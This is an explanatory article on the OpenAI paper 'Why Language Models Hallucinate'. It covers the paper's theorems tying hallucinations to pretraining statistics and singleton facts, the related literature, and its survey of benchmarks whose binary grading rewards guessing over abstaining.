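# "Why Language Models Hallucinate": the OpenAI paper on guessing, abstaining and how models are scored

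## What the paper claims and where it came from

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, assigns probabilities to pieces of text and can use them to write new text. Language models sometimes produce fluent, specific statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) traced hallucinations to two causes: the statistics of a model's first stage of training, and the way most tests then score a guess above "I don't know". Three of the four authors listed OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, as their affiliation. The paper first circulated as a preprint, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

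The preprint opens with a test of DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model. On 11 May 2025 the authors asked it for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and requested the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. When asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year, and two of them named the wrong university.

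### Terms

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. The definition excludes gibberish but includes errors that contradict the user's prompt, which specialists call intrinsic. For example, when the authors asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The invented birthdays are extrinsic errors, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Such mistakes can be expensive. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), the paper's theoretical forerunner, cites lawyers who received a $5,000 fine for submitting legal research with invented cases.

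Kalai and Vempala noted that researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. Weisser, in *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea*, objects to the word itself because it attributes a human psychological state to machines. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the phenomenon differs fundamentally from human perception, but they keep the word.

Developers build a chatbot in stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues a passage with text resembling its training data. The later stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a checker marks correct. Developers then compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and public leaderboards rank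 models by the results. An abstention is a response that gives no answer, such as "I don't know".

Calibration is the least familiar of these terms and the most important to the theory. It means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala point out that a forecaster can be calibrated but useless, for example by announcing the yearly average chance of rain every morning. Base models tend to be well calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. The paper's proofs need only a weak form of calibration, which compares the model with its training data at a single probability threshold.

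### The argument in two parts

The first part is about the base model. Even if the training text contained no errors, a model that matched its statistics would still produce falsehoods, especially about facts that follow no pattern and rarely appear in the text.

The second part of the argument explains why post-training doesn't fully fix this, even though developers can use it to teach a model to abstain. Most benchmarks use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero for an error or an abstention. OpenAI's blog post on the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a question about someone's birthday. A model that guesses "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while "I don't know" guarantees zero. Over thousands of questions, the guessing model scores higher. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student bluffing on an exam.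 They add that people learn the value of admitting ignorance outside school, whereas developers judge language models mainly by exams.

The two parts need different kinds of evidence. A theorem can establish a lower limit on the errors of a certain class of models. The claim about benchmarks is partly about how developers behave. It holds that they train and select models to score well, and that the scores they care about penalize abstention. Evaluations set the incentives under which developers work, but OpenAI concedes that they "do not directly cause hallucinations".

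### Hallucinations as errors of classification

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains the errors that arise in pretraining by comparing text generation with binary classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples to sort items into two classes. In the paper's classification task, the Is-It-Valid problem, the items are possible responses and the classes are "valid" and "error". Half of the items come from valid text and half are errors picked at random.

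Any language model can do this sorting if we accept the responses to which it assigns a probability above some threshold and reject the rest. A calibrated model that generated only valid text would therefore sort well, at least where wrong responses far outnumber right ones. It follows that where valid responses and errors are hard to tell apart, a calibrated model must also generate errors. By the theorem, the error rate in generated text is at least roughly twice the rate of sorting mistakes, after small corrections.

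The blog post illustrates the idea with pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to label millions of pictures "cat" or "dog" because the labels follow visible patterns. If the labels were the pets' birthdays, no algorithm, however advanced, could learn the task. Spelling and matching parentheses also follow patterns, so large models seldom get them wrong, but a little-known person's date of birth, like a pet's birthday, follows no pattern that a model could learn.

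The comparison makes it possible to apply decades of research on why classifiers fail: too few examples, a model too weak for the pattern, a problem too hard to compute, or bad data. Each of these has a counterpart in generated text. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" also uses the comparison to argue that, statistically, errors come from fitting the distribution of language at all, rather than from next-word prediction. Many people blame next-word prediction, reasoning that a model which has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" must invent a date. But any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-word predictions, and human speakers also produce one word at a time. The paper acknowledges that a particular architecture can add errors of its own.

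A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, however badly it sorted valid statements from invalid ones. Vempala raises this objection in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. He answers that such a model would be badly calibrated to its training text, so pretraining would not produce it.

### Beliefs that OpenAI rejects

The blog post lists five beliefs about hallucinations that OpenAI considers mistaken. One is that they are a mysterious glitch, which OpenAI answers with the comparison to classification. Another is that better accuracy will end them, because a model that is always right never hallucinates. OpenAI replies that accuracy will never reach 100%, because there are real questions whose answers no model can determine, whatever its size and however well it searches or reasons, and that what matters is how a model behaves on those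 questions.

According to the post, avoiding hallucinations doesn't require a large model either. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The example is fair, but it also shows that partial knowledge makes the problem harder, and capable models usually have partial knowledge.

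The authors have not always said the same thing about whether hallucinations are inevitable. In the title of the 2023 paper, calibrated models "must" hallucinate, but in the text the authors warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. In the 2025 preprint, they call it inevitable only for base models. Vempala said in his talk that post-training could in principle bring the rate down to zero. Yet Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, a university news article of November 2026, quotes him as saying that "hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". These statements are compatible because a model has to make some errors only if it stays calibrated to its training text. It can avoid them by abstaining, which is a departure from that text.

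Kalai and colleagues use a simple example to show that hallucination is avoidable. They describe a system that combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is of little use. Whether a model can remain broadly helpful while rarely hallucinating is a question for experiment.

An early review, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, points out that abstention helps only if a model's confidence tracks its chance of being right, which it may not do on questions unlike the training data. The reviewer's example alters a familiar riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "he is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. If the prompt has the mother die instead, the surgeon is plainly the father,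 but models have answered that the surgeon is the boy's other mother. A penalty for errors gives a model no reason to abstain when it is confident in a wrong answer. Kalai and his co-authors list unfamiliar questions among the causes of error but propose no separate remedy for them.

### From the 2023 paper to *Nature*

The theoretical half of the argument comes from an earlier paper, which Kalai and Vempala posted in November 2023 and presented in 2024 at the Symposium on Theory of Computing, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Kalai did the work at Microsoft Research before moving to OpenAI. They started from the idea that a model that predicts text well is a poor source of facts. Their example was an invented sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. Phone software is useful when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model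 that makes up whole sentences of this kind will nearly always state something false. Kalai and Vempala showed that, for arbitrary facts, a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data.

That earlier model of the problem had no prompts or abstentions. The 2025 paper included both, derived the older result as a special case of the link to classification, and added the argument about post-training and benchmarks. *Nature* received the manuscript on 1 July 2025. The preprint appeared on 4 September, OpenAI's blog post followed the next day, and *Nature* published the article online on 22 April 2026.

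By then it had a new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which shifts the emphasis from the origin of the errors to the scoring. The *Nature* version keeps the diagnosis of the benchmarks and the theorems, but renumbers the theorems. Theorem 1 now covers models without prompts, Theorem 2 adds prompts and Theorem 3 deals with arbitrary facts. The new version also adds the term "open rubric", for a question that states how errors and abstentions are scored, and an experiment on four frontier models, which are among the most capable available. The experiment filled an obvious gap, since Vempala had described the work in his talk as "entirely theoretical".

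The authors' employers have a stake in the subject. The preprint lists Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang at OpenAI and Santosh Vempala at Georgia Tech. The US National Science Foundation and a Simons Investigator award supported Vempala. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI backs a nine-month-old startup building swarms of AI agents*, Zhang had already left OpenAI in June 2025 to co-found Isara, a startup in which OpenAI later invested. Georgia Tech reports that by November 2026 Kalai had co-founded an AI safety nonprofit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence.

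OpenAI could gain from the reform that the paper recommends. Its blog post compares a newer OpenAI model, which abstains often, with an older one that almost never does and scores slightly higher on accuracy. Scoring that penalized errors would put the newer model ahead. One reader of the review in The Algorithmic Bridge alleged that the authors blamed the evaluations to spare the technology. But the first half of the paper attributes hallucinations to pretraining, with proofs that anyone can check. OpenAI's interest matters more when judging the claim that benchmarks are the reason hallucinations persist.

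### What was old and what was new

Taking points off for wrong answers is an old idea, and OpenAI acknowledges that it "is not new." The paper cites India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the contests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier forms of the American SAT, AP and GRE tests.

The mathematics is old too. In 1970 Chow worked out the best rule for a classifier that may refuse to answer for a fixed penalty, which specialists call the reject option. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development from Chow's work to selective prediction, in which a system answers only some cases and aims to make few errors on those.

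Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, shows how closely the paper's scoring matches Chow's. Kalai and his co-authors choose a confidence threshold t, the probability of being right above which a model should answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t). At t = 0.75 the loss is 3 points (the preprint mistakenly prints 2). An abstention then falls 1 point short of a perfect score, and an error falls 4 points short. Dividing both by 4 gives a penalty of 0.25 for an abstention and 1 for an error. This is Chow's scheme with a refusal penalty of 1−t, and in both schemes the best policy is to answer when the probability of being right exceeds t.

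The authors claim that three things in the paper are new. Their firmest claim is about the link between generating text and classifying it. Proving that one learning problem is at least as hard as another is a standard technique, but they know of no earlier work that connected these two kinds of learning in this way.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, which most earlier work had not done. When the penalty is hidden, a high one favors models that abstain more often and a low one favors models that guess more often, so no single model is best under every penalty unless it is always right. If the question states how confident a model should be before answering, one model can adapt to each penalty and be best under all of them. The paper acknowledges that Wu and colleagues had already put explicit penalties into prompts in 2025.

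The remaining proposal is to change the main benchmarks instead of adding special tests for hallucination. This is also OpenAI's reply to the fifth belief on its list, that the field just needs one good hallucination test. The reviewer in The Algorithmic Bridge considered this proposal and the stated penalty the paper's main contribution. Kalai and colleagues argue for it by contrasting hallucination with a harmless habit, opening too many replies with "Certainly". One dedicated test can cure that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's score on any other test, whereas abstaining when unsure lowers its score on every benchmark that uses binary grading.

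## Theory: why pretraining produces errors on rarely seen facts

Kalai and colleagues criticize benchmarks for preserving a tendency to err that models already have after pretraining. They prove that pretraining produces this tendency in a broad class of models, and the proof uses no facts about neural networks. They treat a base model as a probability distribution over a finite set of plausible strings. Some of the strings are valid (the set V) and the rest are errors (the set E). The training text contains only valid strings.

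### Turning a model into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues turn a language model into a classifier for the Is-It-Valid problem by setting a probability threshold of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The classifier labels a string valid if the model gives it a probability above the threshold, and an error otherwise. This threshold is natural because half of the problem's examples are errors picked at random, and each possible error has a 1/|E| chance of being picked.

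Theorem 1 links the classifier's mistakes to the model's own:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the probability that the classifier mislabels an example. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more possible errors than valid responses. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

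The proof handles strings above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are the errors it accepts. If there are k of these, each has a probability of more than 1/|E| under the model, so the model generates one of them with a probability of more than k/|E|. In the Is-It-Valid problem, the same k strings appear with a probability of only k/(2|E|), because errors make up half of the examples. This difference produces the factor of 2 in the bound.

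Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid strings that it rejects. Suppose 30% of the training text falls there, which makes up 15% of the Is-It-Valid examples. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its own output also falls there, give or take δ. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid strings below the threshold, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold is errors.

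The bound can be very tight, as the example of a single birthday shows. A model that has learned only that a birthday falls on one of 365 days gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and mislabels half of the examples. No date's probability is above the threshold, so δ is 0. Theorem 1 then gives an error rate of at least 99.725%, and the true rate is 99.726%.

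Theorem 2 adds prompts, so the ratio becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt. The theorem assumes that the training data consist of valid dialogues whose prompts have the same distribution as those the model will face. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but they expect even more errors when it doesn't hold.

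This argument depends on δ being small, and there is reason to expect this because pretraining minimizes cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the average, over the training text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each string, so it is high when the model gives training text a low probability. Suppose a model puts 60% of its output above the threshold when 70% of the training text lies there. Multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a number slightly greater than 1, then rescaling so that the total is 1 again, lowers the cross-entropy. The rate at which it changes under this adjustment is exactly δ. A model with a large δ can therefore be improved easily, and training should find the improvement if the network is flexible enough to represent the adjustment.

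That is an argument about where training tends to end up, and a particular model could be an exception. Anyone with the training text and the model's probabilities can check whether it is by counting how many training strings and how many generated strings have probabilities above the threshold. The preprint's evidence, the GPT-4 result, is less direct because it comes from four-option multiple-choice questions.

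### Facts that appear once

The larger err_iiv is, the stronger Theorems 1 and 2 are. Kalai and colleagues calculate how large it must be for arbitrary facts. In their model, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. Each training example pairs a question with either an answer or an abstention.

The key quantity is the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. It is based on an estimator that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The estimator uses the share of a sample that occurs exactly once to estimate the probability that the next observation will be something new. This works because an item removed from the sample at random has no match among the remaining items if and only if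 it was a singleton.

The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. Suppose a corpus states birthdays 100 times, with 80 of the statements about five celebrities and one statement each about 20 other people. The singleton rate is 0.2, although 20 of the 25 people appear only once. The theorem likewise weights errors by how often each question comes up.

If every question has |E| possible wrong answers, Theorem 3 states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

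err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), treats the answer to a question that the training data never answered as if it were drawn at random after training. This leaves the mathematics unchanged because training provides no information about that answer. The classifier can therefore only guess, and it is wrong half the time on these questions. The factor of 2 cancels that half, so the error rate comes out close to the total probability of unanswered questions, which the singleton rate estimates.

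The supplement also proves that the bound can't be improved much. It describes a simple algorithm that memorizes every answer in the training data. When the data has no answer to a question, the algorithm abstains as often as the training distribution does for that question and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated at every threshold, and its error rate is at most sr − sr/(|E|+1) + 13/√N. The algorithm has a complete record of which answers it lacks, but it still guesses because it matches the abstention rate of text whose writers knew the answers and stated them.

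The preprint's introduction summarizes the result: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Substituting sr = 0.2, 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0 gives the following.

| Training examples | Error rate of any calibrated model, at least | Error rate of the memorizing algorithm, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no bound (the formula gives less than 0) | 0.24 |
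| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 1 billion | 0.19 | 0.20 |

So with a million examples, the minimum error rate the theorem guarantees is less than half of the headline 20%, which is itself a hypothetical figure. "At least 20%" applies only to much larger samples, and even then it is rounded up slightly, because a random guess is right once in 365 times.

### Errors from poor models

DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, an error the singleton rate can't explain because counting letters requires no rare fact. Kalai and colleagues attribute it to a poor model, meaning either a type of model that can't represent the pattern or a capable one that training has fitted badly. Language models receive text as tokens, which are chunks of characters, so DEEPSEEK arrives as something like D/EEP/SEE/K and the letters inside a chunk aren't directly visible. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length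 before answering, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably gets 1. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, V3's error came from the model rather than the data.

Theorem 4 covers questions with exactly one valid response and no option to abstain, as on a multiple-choice exam. With C choices, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest Is-It-Valid error that any model of the given type can reach at any threshold. The theorem has no term for calibration. It also gives a useful bound on true-or-false questions, where the other bounds, such as Theorem 1, are useless because |V|/|E| is 1.

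The paper's example is the trigram model, a standard design of the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the two before it. The prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model can't tell them apart. Its lowest possible Is-It-Valid error is therefore one half, and with two possible endings (C = 2) it must choose the wrong one at least half of the time, however much text it is trained on.

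Invented references are harder to classify. Kalai and Vempala give non-existent article titles as their opening example of false output. But a published article's title usually appears many times, in databases and in the bibliographies of later papers. It is seldom a singleton, so Theorem 3 doesn't explain why a model would get it wrong. The likelier fault is in the model, which either didn't store the title during training or failed to retrieve it. Unlike the errors in the birthday result, these could be fixed by a better model or training method without any abstaining.

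Some errors do not depend on how rare a fact is. Models can give wrong answers when a question is too hard to compute, as when they are asked to decrypt a message without the key, and base models can copy falsehoods from their training text.

### How far the theorems reach

Assuming error-free training text makes the result stronger, since false text should only add errors. Kalai and colleagues say that assuming each fact has a single wording also makes it stronger. They may be right about the error rate, but paraphrase makes the singleton rate hard to measure, because someone would have to recognize that an obituary and a genealogy table state the same date.

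The assumption that facts are random and unrelated is more restrictive. Birthdays come close to satisfying it, but a model can infer a person's native language fairly well from their name and place of birth. For facts that can be inferred from other data in this way, the true error rate can be well below the singleton rate.

Calibration has caused the most argument of any condition in the theory. Kalai and colleagues hold that a model can avoid hallucinations by abstaining, whereas some readers, among them the researcher Wei Xing, have taken the paper as a proof that hallucinations are inevitable. The memorizing algorithm shows that Kalai and colleagues are right about the mathematics. If it is changed to abstain on every question whose answer wasn't in its training data, it makes no errors. Its output then no longer resembles the training text, which does answer some of those questions,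 so δ rises from 0 to roughly the singleton rate. If both are 0.2, the lower bound in Theorem 3 disappears. Abstaining at the right moments is harder for a neural network, which has to estimate which questions it can answer correctly, than for an algorithm with a perfect record of its training data.

Giving up calibration doesn't prevent hallucination unless the model also stops making new claims. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) traced hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework to innovation, the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. A model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Under the same basic assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakened as the training data grew, so enough data might still have removed the problem. Das and Srivastava proved that more data alone can't do so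 while the model still innovates. However, their framework assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which excludes arithmetic and anything else that follows a rule.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a different argument to make a much broader claim. They treat a language model as any computable function from questions to answers, and they count it as hallucinating if it gets any question wrong. Their proof uses Georg Cantor's technique of diagonalization. They list all the models, at every stage of training, and all the questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 outputs, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 outputs, and so on, so that every model gets at least one question wrong. A variation on the argument makes each model wrong on infinitely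 many questions.

The proof is sound, but its "truth" is constructed only to make the models on the list fail, and nothing connects it to questions that people ask. A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still rarely hallucinate if those inputs almost never occur, as the title *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) suggests. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may refuse any number of questions, and that one that never answers never hallucinates. They add that their main theorem doesn't apply to models with outside sources such as databases, so it doesn't rule out Kalai and colleagues' combination of a database and a calculator. Their conclusion that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real language models goes further than their proof.

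### Avoiding errors at the expense of breadth

A better objection to the paper's optimism is that a model may have to give up much of its range to avoid errors. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied an idealized learner that sees one valid string after another from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new valid strings, with no feedback on its mistakes. Researchers had known since the 1960s that such a learner can't in general work out which language it is seeing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still learn to generate without error. But their algorithm does this by continually narrowing the range of what it will output, and it may end up producing only a very small part of the language. They compared this to mode collapse, in which a generative model keeps producing the same few kinds of output.

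Kalavasis and colleagues, in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), asked whether the narrowing is necessary. Under their strict definition of breadth, the probability that the generator can produce every unseen valid string must approach 1 as the training sample grows. A follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), concluded that the conflict between validity and breadth is inherent under all the formal definitions the earlier work had considered. Kalai and colleagues accept and summarize these results in their own paper. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of what is valid.

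This is consistent with the claim that abstaining avoids hallucination, because a model that abstains gives up some breadth. The strict definition of breadth also overstates the practical loss, since nobody needs a chatbot that could produce every true sentence. Researchers are now asking how much breadth a generator can keep. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) measures breadth by density, roughly the fraction of the language that the output covers, while still requiring that errors eventually stop. None of these results quantifies the tradeoff for a real assistant.

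### A test with films and biographies

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how singletons, calibration and hallucination are related. The study builds on Kalai and Vempala's 2023 bound, under which the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate (which Miao and Kearns call the "monofact" rate) minus miscalibration and some small terms. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the study for *PNAS*, which published it in February 2026.

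The simpler experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Miao and Kearns took film facts from IMDb, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They controlled how often facts repeated, trained each model on 10,000 statements, and had it generate 10,000 new ones. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

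The hallucination rate rose with the singleton rate, as the theory predicts. It was half what a reader of the "at least 20%" headline would expect, which is consistent with the bound only because miscalibration rose too. Miao and Kearns say they used the bound as a guide and did not check it strictly, since the exact relationship varied considerably between models and datasets.

They then deliberately disturbed the calibration by counting some training examples more than once. In some cases, giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved the bigram models' hallucinations without changing the singleton rate. The effect was largest where singletons were common.

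For the other experiments, they fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on synthetic biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, fewer singletons meant fewer hallucinations. With the rate at 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the smallest T5 model's hallucinations by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same after the repetition began, while the accuracy of a model trained without it kept improving slowly.

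On GPT-2, the same late repetition increased hallucinations. Repetition at the start of training reduced them, but only by 8–10%, and repetition at both stages had no benefit in any model. Of the two designs, GPT-2's is closer to that of current chatbots, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how well the method would work on them. The models were also small and already pretrained, so the experiments test the theory's logic in fine-tuning, not in pretraining, which is the stage the theorems describe.

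Repetition probably works by narrowing what the model generates. Miao and Kearns suggest that it makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so the model generates those more often and generates less from material it has barely learned. They warn that a model could become fixated on the repeated facts, and compare the risk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one internal feature.

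## Survey and observation: how benchmarks grade uncertainty and how released models behave

Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of benchmarks for the guessing that survives post-training.

### Observation 1

Kalai and colleagues state the incentive formally as Observation 1. Under binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the right answer. An answer that is 30% likely to be right earns 0.3 points on average, and one that is 1% likely to be right earns 0.01, while "I don't know" earns 0.

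The proof relies on abstentions always scoring 0 and every binary grader giving 1 point to at least one other response. The model may not know which response that is, but the number of possible responses is finite and their chances of earning the point add up to at least 1, so at least one has a chance above zero. That response has a higher average score than any abstention.

This also applies to models that can search the web, because a search that finds nothing useful leaves the model in the same position. It doesn't apply when "I don't know" is the right answer, as in some questions on BBQ, a test for social bias. In one, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the correct answer to who likely planted the bomb is "unknown."

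Observation 1 gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, which varies a lot. A blind guess earns an average of 0.25 points on a four-option question and 0.1 on a ten-option one, but less than 0.003 on a stranger's birthday. A model that abstains only when it has no idea therefore loses very little score on open questions. A model loses much more by abstaining where it has partial knowledge, which is also where a wrong answer is likely to sound plausible.

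### The survey of ten benchmarks

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four leaderboards in June 2025. Two combine benchmarks that other researchers made. HELM Capabilities, from a long-running evaluation project, uses five, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, for openly available models, uses six. Three benchmarks appear on both lists, so together they use eight different benchmarks. The other two leaderboards, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on their own benchmark. SWE-bench has 2,294 programming problems from GitHub, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard academic questions.

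Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading. SWE-bench, for example, runs tests on a model's proposed change to a program, so a broken change and an admission of failure both score zero. Several of the nine use a language model as the grader, which can recognize equivalent answers such as 1.5 and 3/2. These graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which slightly raises the expected score from bluffing.

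The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" fits the first description better, so it may score below an answer that contains falsehoods. This is an inference from the rubric's wording, and "Why Language Models Hallucinate" did not test how the grader treats actual abstentions.

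Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, based on the confidence that models state in each answer, and treats a high value as a sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues reject this, using two extreme cases. A model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong. If all its answers are right, it has the worst possible calibration error but never hallucinates.

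The first case is weaker than it looks, because a falsehood offered with 0% confidence is hardly a confident falsehood. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" makes a better point, that withholding an answer is often preferable because some users ignore low-confidence warnings. In practice, the metric did detect overconfidence. At the time, every reported model was right on less than 30% of the exam, and most had calibration errors above 70%. A model that is so rarely right can only have such a high calibration error if it claims far more confidence than its accuracy justifies.

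The survey shows that binary grading prevailed on some of the most visible leaderboards of mid-2025. Developers paid attention to these benchmarks. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI had published scores on all three. But ten benchmarks chosen by hand aren't enough to estimate what share of all evaluations penalize abstention. HELM alone contains hundreds of evaluations, some of which accept "I don't know", and the Open LLM Leaderboard had stopped updating by the time of the survey. One of the nine benchmarks with binary grading, IFEval, checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing a summary without commas, where declining to answer is barely relevant.

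### Accuracy and errors on SimpleQA

The *Nature* version of "Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions on which a grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The comparison used a closed rubric, meaning the questions did not state how errors and abstentions would be scored. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on nearly all the rest.

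A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first, with about 200 more correct answers than GPT-5-mini, although it also gave about 2,400 more wrong ones. Deducting just a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. The comparison in the blog post by Kalai and colleagues came from an earlier run, in which o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong.

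The comparison shows that two models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. It doesn't show that accuracy-based scoring caused o4-mini to guess, since the two models differ in many other ways. It also complicates the paper's argument, because OpenAI released the model that abstains while accuracy-based leaderboards were still the norm.

### Tests that subtract points for errors

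Since the preprint appeared, at least one widely used ranking has begun to count wrong answers separately from abstentions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a test called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites the OpenAI paper as part of the reason for building the test. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models answered them without search tools.

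A correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and partial answers and abstentions count as 0. The average is multiplied by 100 to give a score between −100 and 100. The formula adapts one that SimpleQA's creators suggested. With a penalty of 1, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but Jackson and colleagues don't mention it stating a penalty or threshold. This makes the rubric partly open, while Kalai and colleagues recommend a fully open one.

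Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above 0, so a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation of the score, though even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, with 36% accuracy.

The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including partial answers and abstentions. It can therefore differ greatly from the share of all answers that are wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. A model that answered every question and got 90% right and the other 10% wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

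A revised version from October 2026 has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because the company removed questions that had become too easy. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, at 68%. The published rates are enough to work out roughly how many questions the first and third models got wrong:

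| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | −56.2 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | −4.8 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 |

So the ranking still depends on the choice of score, even among much stronger models. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it gives wrong answers to about two-thirds of the questions it doesn't get right, compared with 11% for Carbon. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score isn't among the top three, though, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

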